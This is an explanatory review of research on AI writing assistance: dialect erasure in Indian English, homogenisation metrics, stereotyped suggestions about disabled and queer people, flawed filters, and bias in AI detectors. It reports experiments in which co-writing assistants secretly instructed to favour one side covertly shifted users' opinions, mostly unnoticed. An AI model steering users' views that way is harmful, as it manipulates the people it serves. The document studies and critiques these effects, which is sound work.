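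The strongest evidence comes from the emails. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess whether a writer was Indian or American. It correctly classified 82.9% of the emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions, since 36 of those 65 came from India. Each participant wrote only one email, so each email can be treated as a separate observation, and the drop in accuracy is almost three times its standard error.

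A request for leave doesn't have to mention food or festivals, so the way people wrote must have changed. Better grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, since a grammar checker found no significant fall in errors in the Indian texts. But the program's most common suggestions for the email included "finds you well" and "request a two-week". If Indians and Americans both accept "I hope this email finds you well", their emails will be hard to tell apart, though neither group has adopted the other's style. The emails are therefore better evidence that people wrote more alike than that Indians wrote more like Americans.

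The change in what people wrote about was less clear. One Indian participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate their point, and the two people might have written differently anyway. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and nobody without them did. The share who wrote about Christmas hardly differed, at five of 36 and three of 24.

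The participants may have been unusually familiar with American culture, because they found the study on an international website for paid online work and most had degrees. The effect could therefore be larger on other Indian writers. It could also last beyond one email, since in other experiments, suggestions have shifted people's opinions.

### What happens to "kindly do the needful"?

Autocomplete leaves most decisions to the writer, but a rewriting tool can change every sentence at once. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives the example "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", which is normal in Indian offices. An LLM changes it to "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

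The researchers listed 108 such markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and searched for them in 1,490 texts from email archives, social media and news articles. Five small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, rewrote every text three times, following a different instruction each time. A program then counted how many markers had disappeared.

The paper's headline figure is that the models erased 10.26% of markers, but one of its tables gives 53.1%. Both figures come from the same experiment, and they differ mostly because the researchers averaged different things. Suppose two of ten emails contain two markers each and the other eight contain none. If a model removes one marker from each of those two emails, it has erased two of the four markers, or 50%. But if the percentage is calculated for each email and the other eight count as 0%, the average is only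 10%.

The 10.26% average seems to include texts that had no markers. Navneet and colleagues say they excluded such texts, but they found only 624 markers in total, so at least 866 of the 1,490 texts had none, and their statistical tests appear to include every text. The average also combines all three instructions, one of which asked the model to preserve regional expressions, whereas the 53.1% comes only from the instruction to make the text more professional and grammatically correct. In a smaller discrepancy, the published averages for the three instructions come to 9.7%, not 10.26%. The 53.1% figure is the relevant one for someone who wants to know how much of their Indian English will survive a professional rewrite.

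The losses depended on the kind of marker. Expressions of politeness and social position, such as "Respected sir", disappeared 71.5% of the time, grammatical markers such as "discuss about" 56.3%, and distinctive vocabulary such as "prepone" (to move something to an earlier date) 37.1%.

Navneet and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how well each rewrite preserved the meaning of the original. Across all five models, the more markers a model erased, the better it preserved meaning. Mistral-7B erased the most markers (20.5% on the lower measure) and had the highest score for preserving meaning, 0.857. Qwen3-8B erased the fewest (3.5%) and had the lowest score, 0.589. This pattern suggests that writers do have to choose between keeping their identity and being clear, although Navneet and colleagues conclude that they don't.

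This doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a bad rewrite can keep a marker by accident. For example, if a model responds with a long explanation that quotes "do the needful", the marker counts as preserved, but the meaning score falls because the explanation is so unlike the original email. The study does not report whether this happened. The instruction to preserve regional expressions also reduced erasure without lowering the meaning score, which supports the researchers' conclusion. But a low erasure rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model, and the paper's ranking of Qwen3-8B as the best of the five is misleading.

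Erasing a marker can sometimes help the writer. The instruction called for professional English, and an engineer in Pune who is writing to a customer in Chicago may be glad to replace "do the needful" with something the customer will understand. But if she is writing to a senior manager in Delhi, replacing "Respected sir" with "Hello" could make her seem rude. Only she knows which reader she has in mind. The study can't show which changes such writers would welcome, because no speakers of the three varieties judged the results.

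### Losing a personal style

People who share a dialect also have their own writing habits. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) summarises a study by Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts, in which LLM rewriting kept the main content but weakened clues to the writer's identity.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) tested whether a program could still identify individual writers by their style after an LLM rewrote their messages. For 50 bloggers, the program named the right writer for 81.5% of the original messages but only 15% of those rewritten for clarity and professionalism. The drop for workplace emails was nearly as large. Asking the LLM to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most of the drop.

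The test shows what a program can recognise, and Leon's sister might still recognise his messages when a program couldn't. Some people, such as a tenant who complains anonymously, would also be pleased to be harder to identify. The researchers found that models that corrected only grammar and spelling removed much less of a writer's style. Grammar correction is therefore the safer choice for most people, but it may be more dangerous for an AAVE speaker, because the program may correct the dialect's grammar as if it were an error.

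### Is everyone starting to write alike?

Homogenisation is the tendency of different people's texts to become more alike. Many researchers measure it as Agarwal and colleagues did, by averaging the similarity of embeddings. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, November 2026) showed that this method can give badly misleading results.

Liu had reported that conservative users' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberal users' comments changed much less. To check the measure, the pair cut each of 20,000 comments to various lengths. Average similarity rose from 0.904 when they kept the first ten words of each comment to 0.968 when they kept 150. The comments and their writers were the same, yet this rise was eight times as large as the change Liu had reported. When they replaced every comment with a random one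 of similar length, they still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

If every embedding has a length of 1, the average similarity of a large set of texts is almost exactly the squared length of their average embedding. Anything the embeddings have in common makes the average embedding longer and so raises the similarity, even if it has nothing to do with what people are saying. In the model Liu used, the embeddings of longer texts were closer to one shared direction. Conservative users' comments got shorter until 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and the measure registered this as a change in what they wrote.

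Liu and Shu then rated 31 studies for their exposure to the problem. Two kinds of design were at risk:

- Four of the five studies that used embeddings from models never trained to compare texts were exposed.
- Among studies that used better embeddings but compared different periods, five of nine were exposed, because people's texts may get longer or shorter over time.

None of the 14 studies that used better embeddings to compare groups at a single time was at risk. Agarwal's experiment has this safer design, with random assignment, a commercial embedding model and texts of similar length in all four groups. Its weak point is how it counts pairs, which this critique doesn't address.

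In the study of Change.org petitions by Corpus and colleagues, the petitions became longer as well as more alike, so the similarity measured with embeddings may reflect their length. The comparison with Australia doesn't rule this out, because Australians without full access to the tool had no such reason to write longer petitions. The petitions may really have converged, but checking would require repeating the analysis with length held constant. The finding that the tool did not bring more signatures is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on embeddings.

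Liu and Shu also checked a well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people who received an idea from an AI wrote stories that were more alike. This result held with three different embedding models. They warn against a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what is left, because it reversed the result and made the AI-assisted stories look more varied. So there is good experimental evidence that AI help can make texts more alike, but much weaker evidence that whole websites have converged since ChatGPT.

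### Wording and meaning

Texts can share phrases without sharing ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the two by studying computer code instead of prose. He analysed 61,565 entries to programming contests on the website Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the entries' literal text became more alike, but he found no such trend in how people approached the problems. The convergence was greatest in routine code, such as variable names and loading data, while calls to machine-learning algorithms, which are more central to a solution, did not converge.

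His clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's results repeatable. Programmers already liked to use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the entries that set a seed used 42.

Burtch suggests that people converge on whatever they leave to the AI. A contestant who cares about the algorithm will name it in the instruction, but few people specify a random seed. His evidence does not fully fit this explanation, because contests with more AI-written code also showed some convergence in approach on one of his two measures, about half as much as in wording. His study also compares different periods, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any study of that kind had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Kaggle's rankings also reward people for finding a different solution, which is not true of everyday writing such as a request for leave.

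Still, the explanation fits the Indian writers fairly well. Most of them chose their own festival and celebrity but let the program supply stock phrases. The explanation also shows why autocomplete needs particular care. Somebody who asks for a full draft has to say something about its content first, whereas autocomplete can suggest "pizza" before the writer has thought of a food. She may then accept the program's choice where she would rather have made her own.

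Burtch's distinction is harder to apply to dialect, because changing a sentence's grammar can change what it says, whereas renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does. The charity's tool changed the meaning when it turned "heat be off nights" into "My heating is currently off". In an Indian office, replacing "Respected sir" with "Hello" removes the sign that the writer knows her place in the hierarchy. An embedding might score either pair as close in meaning, so a team that wants to know what its tool removes should show both versions to people who speak the dialect.

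## How do stereotyped suggestions harm the people they describe?

Stereotyped suggestions do most of their harm once somebody accepts them, because readers then take them for the writer's own opinion. When Ruth's manager writes a note introducing her to the team, accepts the suggestion "Despite suffering from" and sends it, Ruth has no chance to reject the wording, unlike an engineer in Pune who can see a program changing her English and undo the change. Ruth's new colleagues conclude that their boss pities her, because they don't know that a program proposed the words.

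### From other people's sentences to Ruth's colleagues

Autocomplete learns stereotyped phrases from its training text and can suggest them more often than they appear there. Suppose 60 of every 100 sentences introducing a disabled colleague in that text mention suffering. A program that shows only the most likely continuation will mention suffering every time it completes such a sentence.

According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with AI suggestions shift from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the suggestions. The manager may have been about to mention Ruth's last job, but is now considering whether "suffering from" sounds right and may never mention it.

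Writers reject some kinds of suggestions more than others. Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, analysed short stories by 414 people, most of whom wrote on a phone keyboard that offered up to three next words. One story was about a detective's partner. Without suggestions, people made the partner a man 6.44 times as often as a woman. When the program suggested only women, they still chose men 1.37 times as often, and they were less likely to accept a word that made the partner a woman than one that made him a man. In 2023, 26.3% of American detectives were women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a program would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time to get that share in the finished stories. A company therefore can't assume that balancing its suggestions will balance its users' writing.

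There is less evidence about how stereotyped suggestions affect readers. A standard account in social psychology holds that stereotypes lead to prejudice and prejudice to discrimination, but Baumler and Daumé point out that it is unclear how far changes in AI-assisted writing affect the people who read it. Even if every colleague treats Ruth well, the note does her a representational harm by describing her as an object of pity.

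### Insults, clichés and gaps

A program can misdescribe Ruth in several ways, and a filter for offensive words would catch few of them.

| Kind of harm | What might happen in a message about Ruth | Would the filter catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning content | The program suggests a slur, or a joke about her intelligence | The slur, probably |
| Pity | It suggests "Despite suffering from" | Probably not, since none of the words is rude |
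| Inspiration cliché | It suggests "an inspiration to us all" | No, because the words are positive |
| Omission | It offers phrases about her courage but none about her work | No, because there is nothing to catch |
| Blocked words | It won't suggest "disabled", so it offers a euphemism | The filter caused it |

Disabled critics use the term "inspiration porn" for portrayals of disabled people that serve mainly to make others feel inspired or grateful. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) includes an example from GPT-4o. When asked for a short story about a blind person completing a task, the model wrote about Emily making coffee, "proving that with determination and skill, she could seamlessly manage daily tasks". The sentence is friendly, but it makes sense as praise only if the reader expected Emily to fail.

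Other groups get flattering stereotypes too. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) cites research in which a model described Black women with words such as "strength" and "resilience". People have long treated these qualities as the answer to poverty and inequality, as if Black women could simply endure such hardship.

### From gloomy models to cheerful ones

Early research mostly found that models associated disability with negative language. In 2020, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues tested how a model's scores changed when a sentence mentioned a disability. Bombieri's team summarise this and similar work as showing that models of that generation scored sentences containing disability-related words as more negative or more toxic. A writing tool that used such scores to hide unpleasant suggestions could hide a harmless sentence just because it mentioned deafness.

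Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues then held focus groups with disabled people about language models. Their 2023 paper's title begins "I Wouldn't Say Offensive but..", and subtle stereotypes have been a main concern of later research. Smith and colleagues took from this paper a prompt asking for stories about disabled people doing a job or a task, which Gadiraju's team had found could produce ableist results.

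By then developers were training models to avoid insulting anyone. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than earlier models. To find out whether models had become too positive, they told three of them to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post introducing themselves. They compared the 1,080 resulting posts with 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people.

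Depending on the model, between 96.4% and 99.7% of the generated posts were positive, while 53% of the real ones were negative. GPT-4o-mini's posts showed no sign of depression even when it was told to write as a person with depression. The models typically used words such as "journey", "grateful" and "community". Disabled people wrote more about pain, doctors, jobs and money, and used words such as "unemployed" and "denied".

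These percentages exaggerate the difference because the two sets of posts had different purposes. People introducing themselves to strangers tend to be cheerful, whereas people often visit a disability forum because something has gone wrong. A fairer test is to give a model the same task with and without a mention of the disability. When Bombieri and colleagues did this, the models associated people more with careers and entertainment when the instruction didn't mention their disability. The note about Ruth could be warm throughout and still leave out her job.

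The cheerfulness also depends on the task. In another study they describe, models filled in questionnaires as if they were disabled people, and reported less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life. A model may therefore write a happy post for a disabled character in one task and describe the character as poor and dissatisfied in another.

*AccessEval* (2025) again found a negative tone when models answered questions that mentioned a disability. Depending on the model, 51% to 59% of these answers scored lower for sentiment than answers to neutral questions. The paper calls such figures decreases in performance, but they are shares of questions. If disability made no difference and no scores tied, about half would be lower by chance, so the answers were only slightly more likely than chance to score lower. Sentiment is also an awkward measure here, because a useful answer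 about travelling in a wheelchair may have to mention stairs and broken lifts. For accuracy, the share of answers that scored lower ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 54% for Cohere's Command-A. These results are harder to interpret without the share that scored higher for comparison.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may have different faults. But the change from gloomy to cheerful output suggests that checking whether a tool says nice things about disabled people can miss stereotypes.

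### Filters that stop the wrong sentence

Filters for harmful language can miss insults and block people who object to them. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) gathered 175 ableist comments and 25 non-ableist ones, mostly from social media. They then collected ratings of these comments from 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people, four LLMs and three toxicity classifiers (programs that score text for abuse).

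Disabled people rated the ableist comments 7.07 out of 10 for toxicity on average, and non-disabled people rated them 6.01. The LLMs' averages ranged from 5.32 to 6.91. The classifiers' scores were much lower, averaging 2.46 according to the paper's text but about 3.6 according to the figures in its table. Because a classifier's score and a person's judgement of severity measure different things, the size of this gap matters less than the kind of comment the software missed. One comment, which praised somebody's fashion sense "even though you can't see", was rated 8.40 for toxicity by disabled people and 2.60 by Gemini.

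Claude and Llama made the opposite mistake with a comment, written mostly in capitals, which said that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur and still hurts them. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, but Claude gave it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. A writing tool that blocked everything scoring 5 or more would block this objection to the slur if it used Claude's ableism scores, and would allow the remark about fashion if it used Gemini's toxicity scores.

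The study included only 25 non-ableist comments, too few to show how often such false alarms occur. But Phutane and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderation software suppressed disabled people's advocacy, treated AAVE as toxic and mislabelled words that queer communities use about themselves. Fiannaca's team saw the same problem in AAC, where filters made it harder for users to swear or be intimate. In a writing tool, users may be unable to tell that a word has been blocked. If a filter removes "disabled" from Ruth's suggestions because the word often appears in abuse, she sees only "differently abled".

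Another 40 disabled people assessed the LLMs' explanations of why comments were ableist. They liked short explanations but found many of the explanations generic or judgemental. Gemini labelled a prayer for God to take away somebody's wheelchair "extremely malicious", but a disabled participant thought that people who say this may just not realise that somebody can need a wheelchair permanently. A well-meaning manager will probably switch off a correction tool that labels their comments malicious.

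### A model as proofreader

GPT-4o did better when Smith and colleagues asked it to correct ableist language in stories. They asked 110 disabled people, all with degrees and some training in disability or diversity, to each read one of seven stories written by GPT-4o, matched to their own kind of disability. The participants marked ableist phrases, explained the problem and rewrote the sentences. GPT-4o separately marked and corrected the same stories. A second group of disabled people with similar training then judged both sets of annotations, believing that AI had written both.

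They agreed with each set equally often, 72.3% of the time on average. Overall, 43.9% preferred the AI's set, 23.4% the human set and 32.7% neither, so nearly two in three of those with a preference chose the AI's. The paper gives the size of this group as 106, 108 and 110 in different places, while the percentages and the statistical test fit 107, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the result.

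They praised its plain language, consistency and short explanations. They valued the human set for its emotional depth and grasp of disability culture, but some found it wordy and complained that its corrections did not match its explanations.

Those complaints may reflect how the researchers made the human set more than how disabled people write. For each story, the team kept phrases that at least two people had marked for a similar reason. GPT-4o drafted summaries of their explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited the drafts to restore the participants' wording. When participants disagreed, the team included both views. A text made this way is likely to be long and contradictory. The result therefore shows that disabled readers preferred GPT-4o's annotations to an edited compilation of many people's remarks. They might still prefer annotations by one disabled editor who had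 an afternoon to work on the story.

The preference also doesn't prove that the AI was right. Readers disagreed with or were neutral about more than a quarter of its judgements, and because they rated only the sentences an annotator had marked, their ratings can't be used to tell what it missed. There may often be no single right answer. Agreement within the first group was low, and only a third of participants thought it was ableist to write that Emily "felt a sense of accomplishment" after making her coffee.

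Phutane's participants were much harsher about AI explanations, but they judged each one on its own or against another model's, so they never had the choice that Smith's participants had. They also read explanations of single comments rather than stories. In a story, a correction can change a detail and keep the author's point, such as by making Emily feel calm instead of accomplished.

Correction can also cause the omissions in the table above. One participant complained that GPT-4o had removed a character's deafness from a story and made the portrayal poorer. Others objected to anyone imposing a single set of acceptable words. Smith and colleagues first gave GPT-4o published guides to inclusive language, but this often made it inconsistent and too critical, so they went back to simpler instructions. They recommend that tools offer several alternatives as suggestions. That would suit Ruth's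 manager, who needs to be told that "suffering from" is a problem, but Ruth needs the tool to make no suggestions when she calls herself disabled.

### Two brides

For LGBTQ people, the clearest evidence concerns suggestions that leave them out. In *INSPO*, Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2023) tested a text editor that offered story ideas from three AI programs and from paid strangers online. One participant writing a queer story said that all the suggestions were about heterosexual relationships. The participant also objected to a line about a woman blushing as people looked at her naked body, because it seemed to treat women as "dispensable".

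This example comes from one person in a three-day pilot. Of the 13 suggestions they received, 12 came from AI programs of the GPT-3 era or earlier, so the example shows that the problem occurred, but not how common it is now. Other participants in the study used the suggestions to check whether a plot was going where a reader would expect. A writer who does that with a queer story and gets only straight couples back may conclude that the story is odd. Huang and colleagues worry that models reinforce established voices in this way and suppress newer ones.

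Baumler and Daumé tested a similar case with far more people. Their participants continued a story that began with either Sherry or Joe being happy to be marrying somebody. Without suggestions, they gave Sherry a husband 5.67 times as often as a wife. Suggesting only women as spouses reduced that ratio to 1.44, while suggesting only men made no significant difference. Without suggestions, participants gave Joe a wife 12 times as often as a husband. The ratio fell to three when the program suggested only men, though that change could have been due to chance.

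Most weddings are straight, so writing mostly about straight weddings isn't evidence of prejudice. The experiment suggests that straight suggestions have little effect on people who were going to write about a straight couple anyway. Someone who has already decided on two brides has to keep rejecting suggestions of a groom, and a count of finished stories doesn't measure that annoyance. Baumler and Daumé also didn't set out to test whether suggestions changed anyone's view of same-sex marriage. Their closing survey asked participants how warm, competent and conservative their friends thought various groups were, as a rough measure of participants' existing beliefs.

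### Do suggestions change what writers believe?

AI writing suggestions can change users' views, at least for a short time and on some political questions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. Everyone then answered a survey about their own opinions.

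People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. Their posts shifted by 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ). Their survey answers shifted less, by 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. With a shift of 0.22, the average person who used the favourable assistant was more positive about social media than about 59% of the control group, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

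Haste explains part of the effect on the posts, which was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still present among those who took four to six minutes. Most participants didn't notice the bias. Even when the assistant's suggestions opposed their own view, only 30% called them unbalanced.

Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers did so in two experiments published in March 2026, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up almost half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

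The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. People weren't randomly assigned to this group, so it isn't strictly comparable with the control group. But in the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, this group should have been further from the program's view than average to begin with, which makes the shift more convincing. A log of rejected suggestions therefore isn't proof that they had no influence on Ruth's email.

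In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. A notice saying that "suggestions may contain stereotypes" would therefore probably do little to stop them from influencing Ruth's manager. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better alongside each biased suggestion. This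 is untested, and it would give people another message to click away.

These results may not extend to beliefs about disabled or queer people. Baumler and Daumé note that stereotypes are often harder to change than views on fracking, and Jakesch's team chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Both teams also instructed their assistants to argue one side, whereas ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction. But the posts that Bombieri's team collected were almost uniformly cheerful although nobody had asked for cheerfulness, so an ordinary model can be one-sided about disability by accident. Neither team that measured opinions tracked them long enough to show whether the shift lasts or grows with daily use.

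None of these experiments focused on disabled people, AAVE speakers or low-literacy users, and they tested opinions on public issues rather than people's opinions of themselves. *Reactive Writers* cites research in which suggestions changed how people wrote about themselves. One of Smith's participants, who had been disabled for a few years, said they still had "much of the negative concepts of disabilities in my head". A program that keeps suggesting pitying phrases when Ruth writes about herself could plausibly strengthen ideas like that, even if she rejects every suggestion.

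## Who is suspected of using AI, and what does suspicion cost them?

Readers often suspect AI when a text is wordy or uses rare words, and they think less of work they suspect, whoever wrote it. Ruth's colleagues mistook a program's phrase for her manager's own opinion. Writers can lose a job or a university place when a reader makes the opposite mistake and takes their own words for a program's. The teacher, employer or editor who makes that mistake may never use the writing tool, but is an indirect stakeholder who largely decides whether using it was worthwhile.

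### An experiment with press releases

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) uses the term "perceptual harm" for the harm people suffer when others think they used AI, whether or not they did. In three online experiments, American adults each read four press releases, supposedly by freelance writers whose names and photos suggested their gender, race or nationality. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how likely it was that AI had written each release, its quality, and how likely they would be to hire the writer.

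In fact, people had written all the press releases. The researchers then made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rarer words, so that "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers".

| Experiment | Participants | How often they suspected AI | Was the difference reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | Yes |
| Race | 334 | White writers 40.2%, Black writers 37.2% | No |
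| Nationality | 272 | East Asian writers 42.0%, white American writers 35.1% | Not once the analysis allowed for writing style |

Hiring scores fell from about 75 when participants were sure a person had written the text to about 40 when they were sure AI had. The drop was similar for every group. Even if suspicion caused the whole drop, a group that readers suspect seven percentage points more often than another would score only about 2.5 points lower on average, although each suspected writer would lose about 35 points.

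Suspicion probably didn't cause all of it. The researchers randomly varied names and writing styles, but they couldn't randomly assign suspicion, and some readers may have suspected AI because they disliked a press release. Asking about AI may also have made people think of it. Kadoma and colleagues did not test disability or dialect, so the experiments can't show whether readers would suspect Leon more than his sister.

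It is unclear how a writer could avoid suspicion, because some participants took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI, while others took them as a sign of a human.

### Real applications

Admissions staff at an American university behaved in much the same way. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analysed 7,462 applications to a master's programme that prohibited AI. It used GPTZero, a commercial detector, to identify mostly AI-written essays. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one.

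After ChatGPT's release, admissions essays improved, particularly those by international applicants. But in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay reduced an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after allowing for hundreds of other details in the application. Comparing only essays of similar quality raised the estimated penalty to 2.6 points, so better writing seems to have offset about one point of it. Unmeasured differences between applicants could explain some of the estimated penalty.

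The university did not run essays through a detector. Five admissions officers judged a sample for the study. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would find the AI one more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays the officers thought were AI.

Raters also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were written by AI, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had written them. Whether AI had actually written an essay made no clear difference to its rating. An applicant who wrote every word but sounded like a chatbot would therefore probably be rated lower too.

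Some readers are much better than others at telling AI writing from human writing, and writers rarely know which kind they will get. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a test in which five people who used LLMs every day made one mistake on 300 articles. It also cites a Japanese survey whose participants recognised human writing as human only 31.5% of the time.

### Detectors in 2023

The best-known early test of AI-detection software found it unfair to non-native English writers. For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for an English test and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that, on average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1%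 of the Americans'. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), adds that 89 of the 91 essays were each flagged by at least one detector.

Liang's team blamed perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* words or word fragments,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(each word | the words before it))

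where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. People with a limited vocabulary also use common words, so a detector that relies on perplexity can mistake them for a machine. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the Chinese students' word choices sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of the essays. A student could therefore escape a false accusation of using AI by using AI.

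The two sets of essays also differed in their writers' ages and tasks, so language may not explain the whole gap. The effect doesn't occur in every language. Al Ali and colleagues found that learners of Czech wrote text with higher perplexity than native speakers, probably because their grammatical errors raised perplexity more than their simple vocabulary lowered it. Three kinds of Czech detector showed no systematic bias against the learners.

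### Detectors now

The best commercial detectors have improved greatly. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three on human writing from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19. GPTZero also flagged almost none of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who took an English test, more often than other applicants.

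A flag still doesn't prove cheating. A detector that wrongly flagged one text in 200 would have about an 8% chance of making no mistakes on 495 passages, yet it would wrongly flag 500 of 100,000 student essays. Chicago Booth reports that commercial detectors are less accurate on passages under 50 words, which would include most of what Leon writes.

Many free detectors remain poor. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 public ones on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Professional human editing reduced one detector's false-flag rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, so a writer who pays for human help can't tell whether it will make an accusation more likely. The study had no native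 speakers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native speakers.

*Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on student essays and compared the results across groups of students. Most of the detectors flagged English learners more often. But a summary by the company Pindrop counts meaningful bias in only 12 of 64 combinations of detector and student characteristic, and the direction of that bias varied. A school therefore has to check for bias in the particular detector it uses.

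The evidence on disabled writers is much weaker. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of other posts. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. That is a difference of about five posts in a thousand, on an obsolete detector, and they could not confirm which writers were autistic. Posts from the autism forums did not have lower perplexity, so Liang's explanation doesn't account for the difference.

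In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) compared four freely available detectors on essays by students with and without disabilities, but it is unclear what their figures mean. They equate low "recall" with mistaking human writing for AI. On that reading, a detector called Desklib wrongly flagged 19% of disabled students' essays and 16% of other students'. If recall means the share of AI texts that a detector catches, as it usually does in this field, their figures imply false-flag rates of only about 2% and 1%. Neither this study nor the one on autism tested the commercial detectors that did well elsewhere.

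### The double bind

Suppose Nadia, who is dyslexic, applies for a master's degree. A reader may decide that she can't write if her essay has her own spelling, or that she cheated if a program has corrected and reorganised it. The admissions study suggests that, on average, applicants lost more than twice as much from suspicion as they gained from better writing. But someone whose unaided essay would put readers off in the first paragraph might still do better with the tool.

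Refusing AI help may not protect Owen from suspicion. Guides to diagnosing autism describe autistic language as formal, repetitive and pedantic, and people describe chatbots' writing in much the same way. Chambers and Kelley cite an autistic professor accused of using AI to write emails and an autistic student accused by her own professor. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported a false accusation, with Black teenagers twice as likely to report one as white or Latino teenagers. The survey relied on self-reports, but it is a reason to test whether readers are more likely to suspect AAVE speakers, whom they may already judge harshly for their dialect.

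### The dispute at universities

Universities have a good reason to ask who wrote an essay. Employers and patients rely on a degree as evidence that its holder can do certain things, and if degrees stop being reliable, honest graduates are harmed too, including disabled ones. Students who let AI write for them may also miss the practice that writing gives. The EDU Ledger's *School Districts and Universities Ban AI* (2026) reports that school districts including New York City and Los Angeles have restricted generative AI, and that educators are now more concerned with making sure students still learn to think than with catching them.

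Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, worries that disabled students will give up legitimate support because they fear a false accusation. He accepts that degrees must reflect what students know, but argues that under a blanket ban on AI, assessments test something else. He uses the term "mediated authorship" for work in which the student supplies the thinking, judgement and argument, and AI helps turn them into written form. For a student who understands the material but finds structuring an essay exhausting, AI removes an obstacle unrelated to that understanding. Everyday programs such as Microsoft Word now include AI, so a ban could also take away help that students already rely on.

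The two sides differ most over structure. Arranging paragraphs may be incidental in a chemistry report, but in a history essay, deciding which point depends on which is arguably the skill the examiner wants to see, so a tool that does this has done part of the assessed work. Morgan's distinction is sensible, but each course has to decide where to draw it.

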